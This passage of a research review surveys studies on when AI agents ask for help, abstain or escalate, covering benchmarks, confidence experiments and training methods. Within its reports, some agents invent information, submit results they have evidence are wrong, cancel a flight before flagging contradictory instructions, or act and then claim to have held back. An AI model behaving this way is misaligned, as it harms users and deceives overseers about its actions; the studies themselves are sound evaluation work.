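An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Agents score badly on this metric whether they ask about everything or about nothing.

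Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the SQL tasks when the prompt included all the missing information, and 39.3% when the model had to decide when to ask. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The next table includes two newer models, for which Trinh and colleagues give no results with full information. All figures are percentages.

| Model | SQL: full information | SQL: must ask | SQL: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
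|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 22 | 67 | 2 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 32 | 67 | 1 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 27 | 59 | not reported | 32 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 44 | 85 | 5 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 57 | 69 | 9 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not reported | 39 | 51 | not reported | 15 | 31 |

The fall in pass rates makes Opus 4.6 look more reluctant to ask than it is. It asked about most of the gaps, but missing one was usually enough to make the result wrong. If it finds each gap in a four-gap task with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. It then has a 36% chance of finding all four at least once in three attempts, which is close to the observed 39%.

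The GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 models instead asked too few questions, averaging 1.0 and 1.7 per SQL task, although the tasks contain four gaps on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but only 36% of its questions addressed a gap. These numbers depend partly on how strict the tool is. It rejects broad questions, and if a question covers two gaps, it answers for only one. A helpful colleague would often give a partial answer to a broad question, so an agent that often asks broad questions may do better with people than its precision suggests.

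Such behaviour can change quickly between releases. GPT-5.5's recall on the software tasks was 55%, twice GPT-5.4's, and the pass rate rose from 1% to 32%. Some of that rise may come from better programming ability, which testing both models with full information would show. Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 on the software tasks but had a lower Ask-F1 on SQL.

Agents sometimes failed even though they had noticed the problem. Trinh and colleagues used another language model to classify failed attempts. On SQL tasks with ask_human available, Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or invented information in 20 failed attempts. In 8 of those, it submitted its result despite explicit evidence that the result was wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex did the same in 12 of 34. Both groups are small compared with the total number of failures, most of which involved faulty reasoning, but they show that better detection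 of uncertainty wouldn't prevent every failure.

These scores don't show which part of training is responsible. Trinh and colleagues argue that developers train models for completed tasks and human preference, and that neither reward penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. A completion reward does penalise this if the checker tests for what the user meant. Their argument holds when the agent's guess passes the check, or when every training task is specified so fully that the agent never needs to ask. Comparing the same model before and after outcome-based training would test the argument directly, but *HIL-BENCH* compares only finished models.

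### Paying for useful questions

Trinh and colleagues did train one model themselves, to find out whether a reward can teach it to ask. They used reinforcement learning and LoRA on Qwen3-32B, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain. The reward had two parts:

1. Each question that targets a planted gap earns 0.3. An irrelevant question, or one about a gap already filled, costs 0.1.
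2. At the end, the agent earns the share of the task's gaps that it asked about.

In a task with four gaps, the first useful question earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, or 0.55. If the agent thinks that a question has a chance p of hitting a new gap, asking pays when

0.55 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p),

which means p above about 0.15. For tasks with three to five gaps, this break-even point lies between 0.14 and 0.17. An agent just above it would ask six or seven questions for every useful one, far more than most users would put up with. The reward does stop short of favouring endless questions. Finding four of five gaps with 50 questions earns −2.6.

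The reward does not depend on finishing the task, so an agent that asks four perfect questions and then submits an empty query receives the full reward of 2.2. The trained model still improved on held-out tasks in both domains, in precision, recall and pass rate, presumably because it had kept enough of its original ability to use the answers. With 30 test tasks, one extra success raises the pass rate by 3.3 points, so the direction of the gains is better established than their size.

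A completion reward would also favour asking in these tasks, because an agent can almost never pass without filling the gaps. But it might not teach the agent anything. Suppose a model asks about each of four gaps with a probability of 20%. It fills all four in only 0.16% of its attempts, so almost 99% of GRPO groups of eight contain no attempt that fills them all. Those groups give the model no signal that its questions helped. Rewarding each useful question avoids this, since the agent gets some reward for the first gap it finds. Trinh and colleagues did not train a model on completion alone for comparison, so how much their reward adds is unknown.

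Both training methods also require someone to deliberately remove information from requests. The scorer can identify a useful question because it has either a list of the gaps or the original request. Ordinary work comes with neither, so a developer who wants to apply these rewards to records of real use would first have to decide which questions users would have been glad to answer.

### What carries over to other tasks

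Training on SQL tasks alone also improved the model's Ask-F1 on software tasks, and vice versa. The gains were consistent but smaller than those from training and testing in the same domain. Trinh and colleagues call this the strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve and acting on it.

A model could learn a simpler lesson that would transfer just as well, namely that each task is missing a few specific values and that narrow questions get them from the ask_human tool. The two domains share that tool, the model that judges the questions and the agent software. Annotators planted the gaps in both according to the same rules, and every task has at least three. A model that learned this lesson would ask better questions in both domains without being any better at judging whether it needs to ask.

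Fully specified tasks would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned only to expect gaps would ask questions about these tasks too. Sun and colleagues tested their agents this way. After training, the share of sessions with at least one question rose from 50% to 100% on vague software requests and from 51% to 85% on vague research questions. It remained low on precise requests. Their training data included one precise version of each request for every twelve vague ones, so the agent had some practice telling them apart.

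They also tested the agent on repairing the code instead of finding functions. On 100 vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and the average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8. On precise versions of the tasks, the success rate went from 55.8% to about 53.0%, a difference well within the noise for a test of this size. The new task was harder, but it still used bug reports and a simulated user, so the result only shows transfer to a similar task.

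Training and later use differ most in *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), in which Levy, Yehudai and colleagues trained a model on question answering and then placed it in a customer-service agent. Their training tasks require several facts, some of which the model can look up only after finding others. One copy of Qwen3-8B, the questioner, either chooses the next question or stops. During training, its questions are search queries, not requests to a person.

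To train the questioner, Levy and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They take a recorded attempt, go back to one step, and sample eight alternative questions.
2. They let the attempt continue after each question and see how much of the required evidence it finds.
3. The questioner first learns to imitate good decisions, and then DPO trains it to prefer the questions that led to more evidence.
4. A final round of DPO adds pairs in which asking is better than stopping, taken from steps where evidence is still missing.

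The customer-service tests came from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. Without further training, the questioner raised the success rate on retail tasks from 13% to 34% with one prompt and from 12% to 32% with another. It did better than the untrained model on ten of the 25 tasks and worse on none, and asked about 1.3 fewer questions per conversation. A prompted model about 15 times as large completed 17% and 19% of the retail tasks. On 17 airline tasks, the questioner raised the success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points.

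These gains come mostly from learning to look things up. In one example, a customer wants a different size of boots and gives a name and postal code. The untrained agent asks sixteen times for an email address and order number, which the customer can't provide. The trained agent succeeds by using the name and postal code to find the account, then the order, then the boots. Looking things up is valuable because an agent should defer only what it can't find out alone, but it is a different skill from recognising that only a person can decide something.

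Learning when to stop asking was harder than learning what to ask. Levy and colleagues trained the model on each kind of preference separately and tested it on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark. When trained only on comparisons between questions, the model stopped in 99% of cases where it had all the evidence, but kept asking in only 86% of cases where it didn't. When trained only on pairs that favoured asking over stopping, it stopped in 10% of the complete cases and kept asking in almost 100% of the incomplete ones. The combined version scored 43% and 94%. On StrategyQA, another benchmark, the final model asked less often than the untrained one when evidence was still missing.

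The evidence for transfer is therefore encouraging but narrow. Levy and colleagues used imitation and DPO, with labels based on the evidence each question led to, and did not compare this with reinforcement learning on completed tasks. Their retail test was small, and they detected no difference between the trained and untrained models in how many follow-up messages the customer had to write. The experiment supports the claim that a model can learn to choose more useful questions in one setting and apply that skill in another. It does not show whether a learned judgment about when to involve a person also carries over.

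### How current agents behave when they should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize when they should not carry out a task, and counts either refusing or asking for help as correct in those cases. It contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version, but in the other it should refuse or ask because a parameter is missing, a tool fails or two records conflict. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

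Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6% on tasks where the agent should act and 59.1% on tasks where it should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on pairs of these tasks, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and abstained correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. Within a model, success on the acting half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the abstaining half.

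Some of the failures are milder than the averages suggest: in 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent took no harmful action but also didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 2.6%, it acted first and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When a problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent.

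The rate of correct abstention rose between generations by 13 points in the Claude family and 22 points in the Gemini family, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Liu and colleagues conclude that improving task performance won't close the gap by itself. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it can't show that completion rewards caused the declines, because developers change many things between models.

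An agent may also judge a situation sensibly but act differently when carrying out the task. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 48 short scenarios, each in two forms. Each model first saw a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. It later received the same scenario as a task to complete with simulated tools. A structured way to ask the user was always available.

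All ten models asked less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments and stopped with a question in 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0% and 6.7%. But the tasks differ from the judgments in several ways. In the tasks, the model doesn't see the proposed action and the instructions never mention permission, so Pochampally doesn't attribute the gap to any one cause.

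One innocent explanation is that an agent free to choose its own action picks a safer one that needs no approval. Two reviewers checked 200 sampled calls to the proposed tools and estimated that about 95% of such calls carried out the intended action, so safer choices explain little when the models called the proposed tool. But the models did so in only 60% to 84% of the tasks, and some of the remaining attempts may have been more cautious.

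Presenting the same decision in five equivalent ways also changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points. When instructions are vague, the correct answer is also uncertain. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios and disagreed on almost half of them.

Clear rules removed most of the difficulty of deciding when to ask. Pochampally tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on cases where a written policy settled whether to act or ask. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases that required acting and those that required asking, was between 97.3% and 100%, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. They made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from a retail benchmark, where they had working tools. Developers who know in advance which actions need approval can therefore avoid many errors by listing those actions in a written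 policy. The tests were short and the rules unambiguous, so the results don't show whether an agent would still follow such a policy many steps into a long task.

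## Whether a model's confidence governs its decision to escalate

A written policy can cover only the decisions its author foresaw. For the rest, an agent has to rely on its own estimate of whether it is right. In most experiments that measure confidence and action separately, confidence influences which questions a model defers. The downsides of asking and of being wrong should determine how confident a model must be to act without asking, but they often have little effect.

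### Does confidence affect the decision at all?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions about obscure facts. They measured its confidence as the temperature-scaled probability of the option it chose. When they asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option, GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. A rise of 0.1 in the confidence measured earlier lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

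The researchers also tried to change the decision to abstain by directly changing confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged the model's internal activations over 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones, and added a scaled version of the difference to the activations while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence.

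That effect is large, but it may not come from the model's confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues ranked the questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so the difference they added may encode the choice to answer. In a follow-up analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the answers. Because the model always gave its most probable option, this is close to saying that it abstained less.

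All seven open models that You and colleagues tested also deferred more often when they were less confident. When waiting for an expert carried no penalty, the models consulted one on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth, and on 0% to 52% in their most confident tenth.

Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. If so, some of the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actions is not evidence that it has judged its own accuracy well.

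### Thresholds that differ from model to model

To see where models set the threshold for escalating, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told them how likely they were to be right. In the four main tasks, drawn from records of human decisions, the model predicts whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether raters called a comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer preferred. The prompt includes a statistic, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After predicting, the model chooses whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

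All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column below shows, as a ratio, how bad an error would have to be relative to an escalation for that threshold to be correct.

| Model | Implied threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
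|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A value above 100% means that the fitted line predicts frequent escalation even when the model is certain to be right. It should not be taken literally, because several models' escalation rates rose and fell instead of following a line. Still, the models differ enough that, with an 80% chance of being right, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate. Larger models were more cautious in one family and less cautious in another.

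None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt didn't mention costs. But a developer who replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often people review decisions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the statistic from the prompt to infer how accurate each model believed itself to be. For example, if a model escalates 40% of the time both without the statistic and when told it has an 85% chance of being right, they infer a self-estimate of 85%. By this measure, models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 cases. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out, ranging from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

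The models never stated these estimates. The method assumes that a model's escalation rate depends on its confidence in the same way with and without the statistic. A model that had an accurate estimate but didn't use it to decide whether to escalate would look miscalibrated, so this part of the experiment can't distinguish a wrong estimate from an unused one.

### Asking when asking always loses

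You and colleagues designed a test in which the correct choice doesn't depend on confidence at all. Their models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions, earning 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They could instead consult an expert of stated accuracy *a*, paying a fixed fee *f* and a waiting cost *w* whether or not the expert was right. Consulting has the higher expected score when

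confidence < *a* − *f* − *w*.

If an expert is right 80% of the time, and the fee and waiting cost are 0.1 each, a model should consult the expert only if its own confidence is below 0.6. Combining three levels of expert accuracy, three fees and six waiting costs gives 54 conditions.

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a right answer from the expert scores −0.5 or less, while a wrong answer without help scores 0. So even a model that is certain to be wrong should answer alone. All seven models still consulted the expert, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. Miscalibration can't explain this, because no level of confidence makes consulting the better choice.

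The models also responded weakly to the expert's accuracy. When consulting was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the models' consultation rates by 42 to 72 percentage points under the scoring rule. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6, so no model can have been close to the right rate at both accuracy levels.

Small costs sometimes made models ask the expert more often instead of less. In four models, raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 increased asking by 12 to 14 percentage points. Telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, increased asking in five of the seven models, by up to 23 percentage points. Perhaps any extra text about the expert makes models more likely to ask, whatever the text means.

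The seven models are not a random sample, because You and colleagues chose only models that asked between 5% and 95% of the time when an expert with 80% accuracy was free. This ruled out models that almost never ask. In a broader test of 46 models, the asking rate at the highest cost, where consulting guaranteed a loss, was clearly above 5% in 28 models and above 50% in 16.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found the opposite error. They let models answer or abstain, scoring abstention 0 and deducting between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one, and their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

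In that experiment, some models' decisions did not follow from their stated confidence. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 51%. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 91%. For penalties of 10 and more, GPT-5-nano's decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. The model was also overconfident, but acting on its stated confidence would have prevented most of the losses.

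### Working out which option is better

You et al. tested whether their models could handle the numbers. All seven identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. When the prompt gave the model's own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost, the models chose the action with the higher expected score only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering. When the prompt gave the two expected scores directly, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

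The models therefore seem to have difficulty combining the numbers. If the model is right 60% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and consulting the expert carries a penalty of 0.4, the model has to subtract 0.4 from 0.9 and compare the result with 0.6. You et al. turned reasoning off and read the decision from the first token of the response, so the models could not write out the subtraction first. Agents that reason before acting might do better.

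DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models escalate when their confidence is low. They told the models that a wrong action carried four times the penalty of escalating, so a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident that its action is right. The table shows how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
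| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extended reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Two of these rows are hard to interpret because the researchers graded the models against a cost ratio that those prompts didn't include. The clearest comparison is between the two prompts that did include the costs, where reasoning added 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 11 for GPT-5-mini, although the tests with reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition.

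Reasoning alone doesn't ensure that a model acts on its confidence. Wang and colleagues tested several reasoning models on HLE, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, followed the policy implied by its own confidence only 12% of the time under high penalties. One difference from the loan and hotel tests is that those prompts supplied the chance of being right as a number, while Wang and colleagues' models had to produce that number themselves and apparently didn't use it.

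### A rule outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by letting a program make the comparison. You et al. tested this with eight models on 2,000 trivia questions. Each model could answer or call a larger one, Qwen3-32B, which was right 64% of the time. For each question, the program chose between the same two stored answers, the model's own and Qwen3-32B's, by applying the expected-score rule to the model's calibrated stated confidence. It earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models did when they made the choice themselves.

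A version that ignored confidence on individual questions and used only each model's average accuracy on other questions did just as well. It gained 0.185 to 0.276 points. Using confidence for each question changed the score by −0.011 to 0 points compared with this version.

The gain in the first result comes from taking account of the costs, not from identifying which questions the model is likely to get wrong, so it does not show the value of calibrated confidence. With a single average, the program makes the same decision about every question at a given cost. If a model is right 40% of the time and the expert 64%, the program consults the expert on every question when consulting costs less than 0.24 and on none when it costs more. An agent that can consult the expert on only one decision in ten needs to identify the decisions it is likely to get wrong.

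The choice of costs doesn't explain the result. In 7 of the 18 conditions, the costs were so extreme that the rule made the same choice at any confidence, so both versions had to score the same. Averaged over the other 11, using confidence still did no better, and was up to 0.018 points worse.

One possible reason is that confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-4-E4B-it had the same calibrated confidence, 0.516, on every question. Another possible reason is that the rule assumed the expert had a 64% chance of being right on every question, though questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a larger one.

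Suppose the small model gets 60% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, while the expert gets 88% and 40%. With equal numbers of each, the model averages 40% and the expert 64%. If consulting deducts 0.1 points, the expert's average score is 0.54. The confidence-based rule compares this with the model's 0.6 on easy questions, so the model answers them without consulting and scores 0.60 points on each instead of 0.78. The rule based on average accuracy compares 0.4 with 0.54, so the model consults on everything and scores 0.09 points more per question overall. A good deferral rule needs to predict where the expert will do better than the model, rather than only where the model will fail.

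Wang and colleagues' main repair, which applied an outside rule to the models' stated confidence, looks less effective against the same control. The repair raised the scores of all ten models on HLE under high penalties. For GPT-5-nano, the score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. But all ten scores remained negative. None of the models was accurate enough on HLE to make answering every question worthwhile, so a rule based on average accuracy would have abstained on all of them and scored 0, beating the rule based on confidence.

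### Committing to questions that nobody can answer

In both experiments, a model that knew more could have answered correctly. In the preprint *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, the independent researcher Aggarwal (2026) instead asked 12 frontier models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days. Price movements over such a short period are close to a coin flip, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web for information available at the time, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted every answer as a commitment.

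| Information shown with the question | Rate of commitment |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The models could read the panels accurately. In a related test, when the panel contained the answer to a question, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value, the models were right 99.9% of the time they answered.

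Commitment rose by 48 points, while the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. Aggarwal concludes that the models' decisions changed but their beliefs barely did. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the prompt asked for a probability only when a model chose to answer, so nobody measured what the models believed when they declined. The first average therefore comes from about 30 answers and the second from 257, mostly to different questions or from different models.

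Most of the forecasts were also close to 50%. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away. A forecast of 53% for a coin flip is nearly right, and some clients might prefer it to a refusal. But the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% every time.

A second experiment suggests that the panel's appearance matters more than its contents. On 24 new cases, commitment was 24.5% with a short panel, 37.6% with a full one, and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number came from another date. But a few models account for nearly all of this effect. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 4.2% with the short panel to 62.5% with the full one, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0% to 45.8%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 0% to 12.5%. Four models never committed, three did so on at least 88% of cases whatever the panel, and the remaining two changed only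 a little. (One of the four mostly gave output that Aggarwal's program couldn't read.)

Even these labels don't carry over between sets of questions. On a mix of cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions, Haiku never committed and Opus committed 86.1% of the time.

When Aggarwal added a short instruction to judge whether the question was knowable before choosing, the models' commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%. With the first instruction, the models called 90% of the questions unknowable when they saw the full panel. Across the bare and full-panel prompts, they then answered 0.4% of the questions they had called unknowable. The models could make the right judgment, and they acted on it once they had written it down. But the instruction may also have worked as a hint, since describing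 50% as a coin flip was enough to suppress the effect in pilot runs.

### Why models ask too much in one setting and too little in another

A model that asks for help at nearly the same rate whatever the penalties will ask too much in some settings and too little in others. For example, a model that always defers on half of all questions defers too often when the penalty for asking is larger than the penalty for a wrong answer, and too rarely when one wrong answer cancels the reward from a hundred right ones. You et al. tested the first situation and Wang et al. tested the second. Insensitivity to penalties can explain both results without a general tendency towards caution or boldness.

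The fixed rate seems to depend on what the model can do instead of answering. Consulting an expert still produces an answer, while abstaining does not. Outcome-based training could cause the difference in rates, because it can reward consulting an expert but not abstaining. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

Prompt wording also strongly affects how often models abstain. Kumaran and colleagues warned their models that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o then abstained on more than half of the questions, and Llama 3.1 70B on only 4%. In another test, they told Gemma 3 27B to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the first version of the prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at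 a threshold of 100%.

Finally, deferring takes more work in some tests than in others. In these multiple-choice tests, a model defers by writing a single digit listed in the prompt. In *HIL-BENCH*, where several agents asked too little, the agent first had to notice a gap and then write a question narrow enough to fill it. A model can defer too often when the prompt lists that option and still fail to ask when nothing in the prompt suggests it.

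### Training the decision itself

The decision to escalate can fail even when the confidence estimate is sound, so developers can also train that decision separately. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out a short calculation. The model copies its chance of being right from the prompt, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio *R*, and escalates if the result is above 1. After training on three of the four tasks, it chose correctly in every test case with the original wording, including those from the film task, which was left out of training. When costs were stated in dollars, accuracy was at least 98.3%.

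Without the statistic in the prompt, accuracy fell to about 84%. The model still applied the rule it had learned in training and did the arithmetic correctly, but training had not taught it to estimate the chance of being right. It made up a number instead, usually between 75% and 85%. Any number in that range gives a result of 0.5 or less at *R* = 2, so the model acts, and at least 1.2 at *R* = 8 and above, so it escalates. The decision then depends on the costs and hardly at all on the case. At *R* = 4, where the chance of being right matters most, accuracy fell to between 48% and 68%.

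You et al. trained three of their models to choose between answering and consulting, using the models' own measured confidence to determine the better choice. The models' regret, the average number of points lost per question by not choosing the action with the higher expected score, fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 to 0.016–0.041.

Calibration hardly changed, with ECE shifting by −0.020 to +0.034, which shows that better decisions don't require better calibration. The small change is unsurprising, because the training penalized changes to the probabilities that the models gave to the answers when they had no option to consult.

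The trained models also became less consistent. An expert with 80% accuracy and total costs of 0.3 offers the same expected score as one with 60% accuracy and costs of 0.1, so a model should make the same choice for both. You and colleagues compared choices within sets of three conditions that had equal expected scores. The choices differed in 5% to 10% of the sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

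Part of this increase arises because the trained models respond to the conditions, whereas a model that always consults is perfectly consistent but often wrong. When You and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the waiting cost fixed at 0.20, its choices differed in fewer than 1% of the sets, but it almost never switched between answering and consulting as the expected score changed. Its regret fell by only 51%, compared with 80% when the same method used varied waiting costs. Even so, the inconsistency means a developer can't predict a trained model's choice from the expected scores alone. At waiting costs higher than those used in training, regret rose in SmolLM3-3B but fell in the other two models.

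Aggarwal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline unknowable questions, using 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. On the original 40 market questions, the trained model never committed to an answer, with or without a panel. It still answered every matched question that the panel could settle, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. Aggarwal compares it with the 12 frontier models but gives no results for the 3B model before training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

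The training worked poorly when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability, with no reasoning. The model then often called the search tool instead of declining, although no search can reveal a future price. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8%, depending on the training run. In one run of a variant that left out 24 sports questions, the model committed to a probability on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions with a full panel.

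Aggarwal's explanation is that the model needs room to reason. That fits the training prompts, which put the reasoning before the decision, but not the original market prompt, where the reasoning line comes after the decision and so can't have influenced it. The model may instead have learned to decline only in formats similar to its training examples.

Training also made the models' stated confidence less reliable. The example answers used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. In the format without reasoning, the trained models stated an average confidence of 84% on answerable questions but got only 57% right. Training that improves the decision to escalate can therefore make stated confidence less accurate, just as improving confidence estimates can leave that decision unchanged.

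### What these experiments can show about preference tuning

None of these experiments compares a model before and after ordinary preference tuning, so they can't show whether that tuning weakened the link between confidence and action. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared finished models that differ in size, data and every stage of training. Their thresholds show that the result of training is hard to predict, but not which stage produced it. You et al. compared the same models before and after training, but those models had already been through post-training, and the new training directly targeted the decision to consult.

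Aggarwal came closest by adding a round of DPO after supervised training. Calls to the search tool on the market questions with two prices fell from 27 of 40 to 1 of 40, and the model declined instead. But the preferred answers in that round were the correct decisions in made-up cases, not the choices of human raters. DPO can therefore strengthen deferral when the preference pairs reward it, but this result is weak evidence about the effect of pairs that reward helpful or confident answers.

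A direct test would use an open model with a published version from each stage of training. Researchers could measure each version's confidence without offering a way to defer, then let it defer under penalties of different sizes. If preference tuning changed only the model's confidence, a program that corrected the probabilities would restore good decisions. If tuning changed how the model uses its confidence, the versions would defer at different rates even when confidence and penalty were the same.

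Comparisons between finished models suggest that better calibration doesn't reliably bring better decisions. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured how closely seven models' actions followed their confidence when they placed bets, used a search tool and responded to users who challenged their answers. The correlation between this consistency and calibration averaged only 0.17 across the tests, and in some of the betting tests the better-calibrated models were less consistent. With seven models, any single correlation is very uncertain.

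The betting test also shows that a model can bet correctly in a simple case and still fail to apply the same rule to its own forecasts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed perfect bets on a fair coin, where the probability was obvious. When Pal and colleagues asked about real future events and gave the market's odds, no model bet on the side favoured by its own forecast more than 79% of the time. Seeing the odds could reasonably move a model's forecast towards the market's and make its bets smaller, but a partial move would not change which side it should bet on.

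## Training multi-step agents to predict their own failure

An agent repairing software may take dozens of steps before anyone can check the result, whereas a bet or a multiple-choice answer is a single decision. At each step, the agent has to decide whether to continue, so it needs to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed given everything that has happened so far. This differs from confidence that the current step is correct, which is often poorly defined because a task may have many valid routes.

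### From single steps to whole tasks

Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at every step it reaches, it completes 55% of tasks that take 30 steps and 13% of tasks that take 100.

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps, and each succeeds only if the same coin flip lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, so the calibrated confidence for each is 50%. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead needs tails, the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. The correct calculation multiplies the probability that each step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded, and it assumes the agent can't recover from a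 failed step.

Timing matters too, because a warning that an agent will delete a file is useful only before the deletion. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the "intervention advantage", which is the expected result if someone steps in now minus the expected result if the agent carries on. If two runs each have a 70% chance of failing, it is worth interrupting one that lacks a date the user could supply in a minute, but not one that has already overwritten the only copy of the data.

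### What untrained agents predict

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to predict success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial software repairs. One agent did the repair, and a separate agent built on the same model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. The table shows the average estimates at different points in the work.

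| Model | Actual success | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
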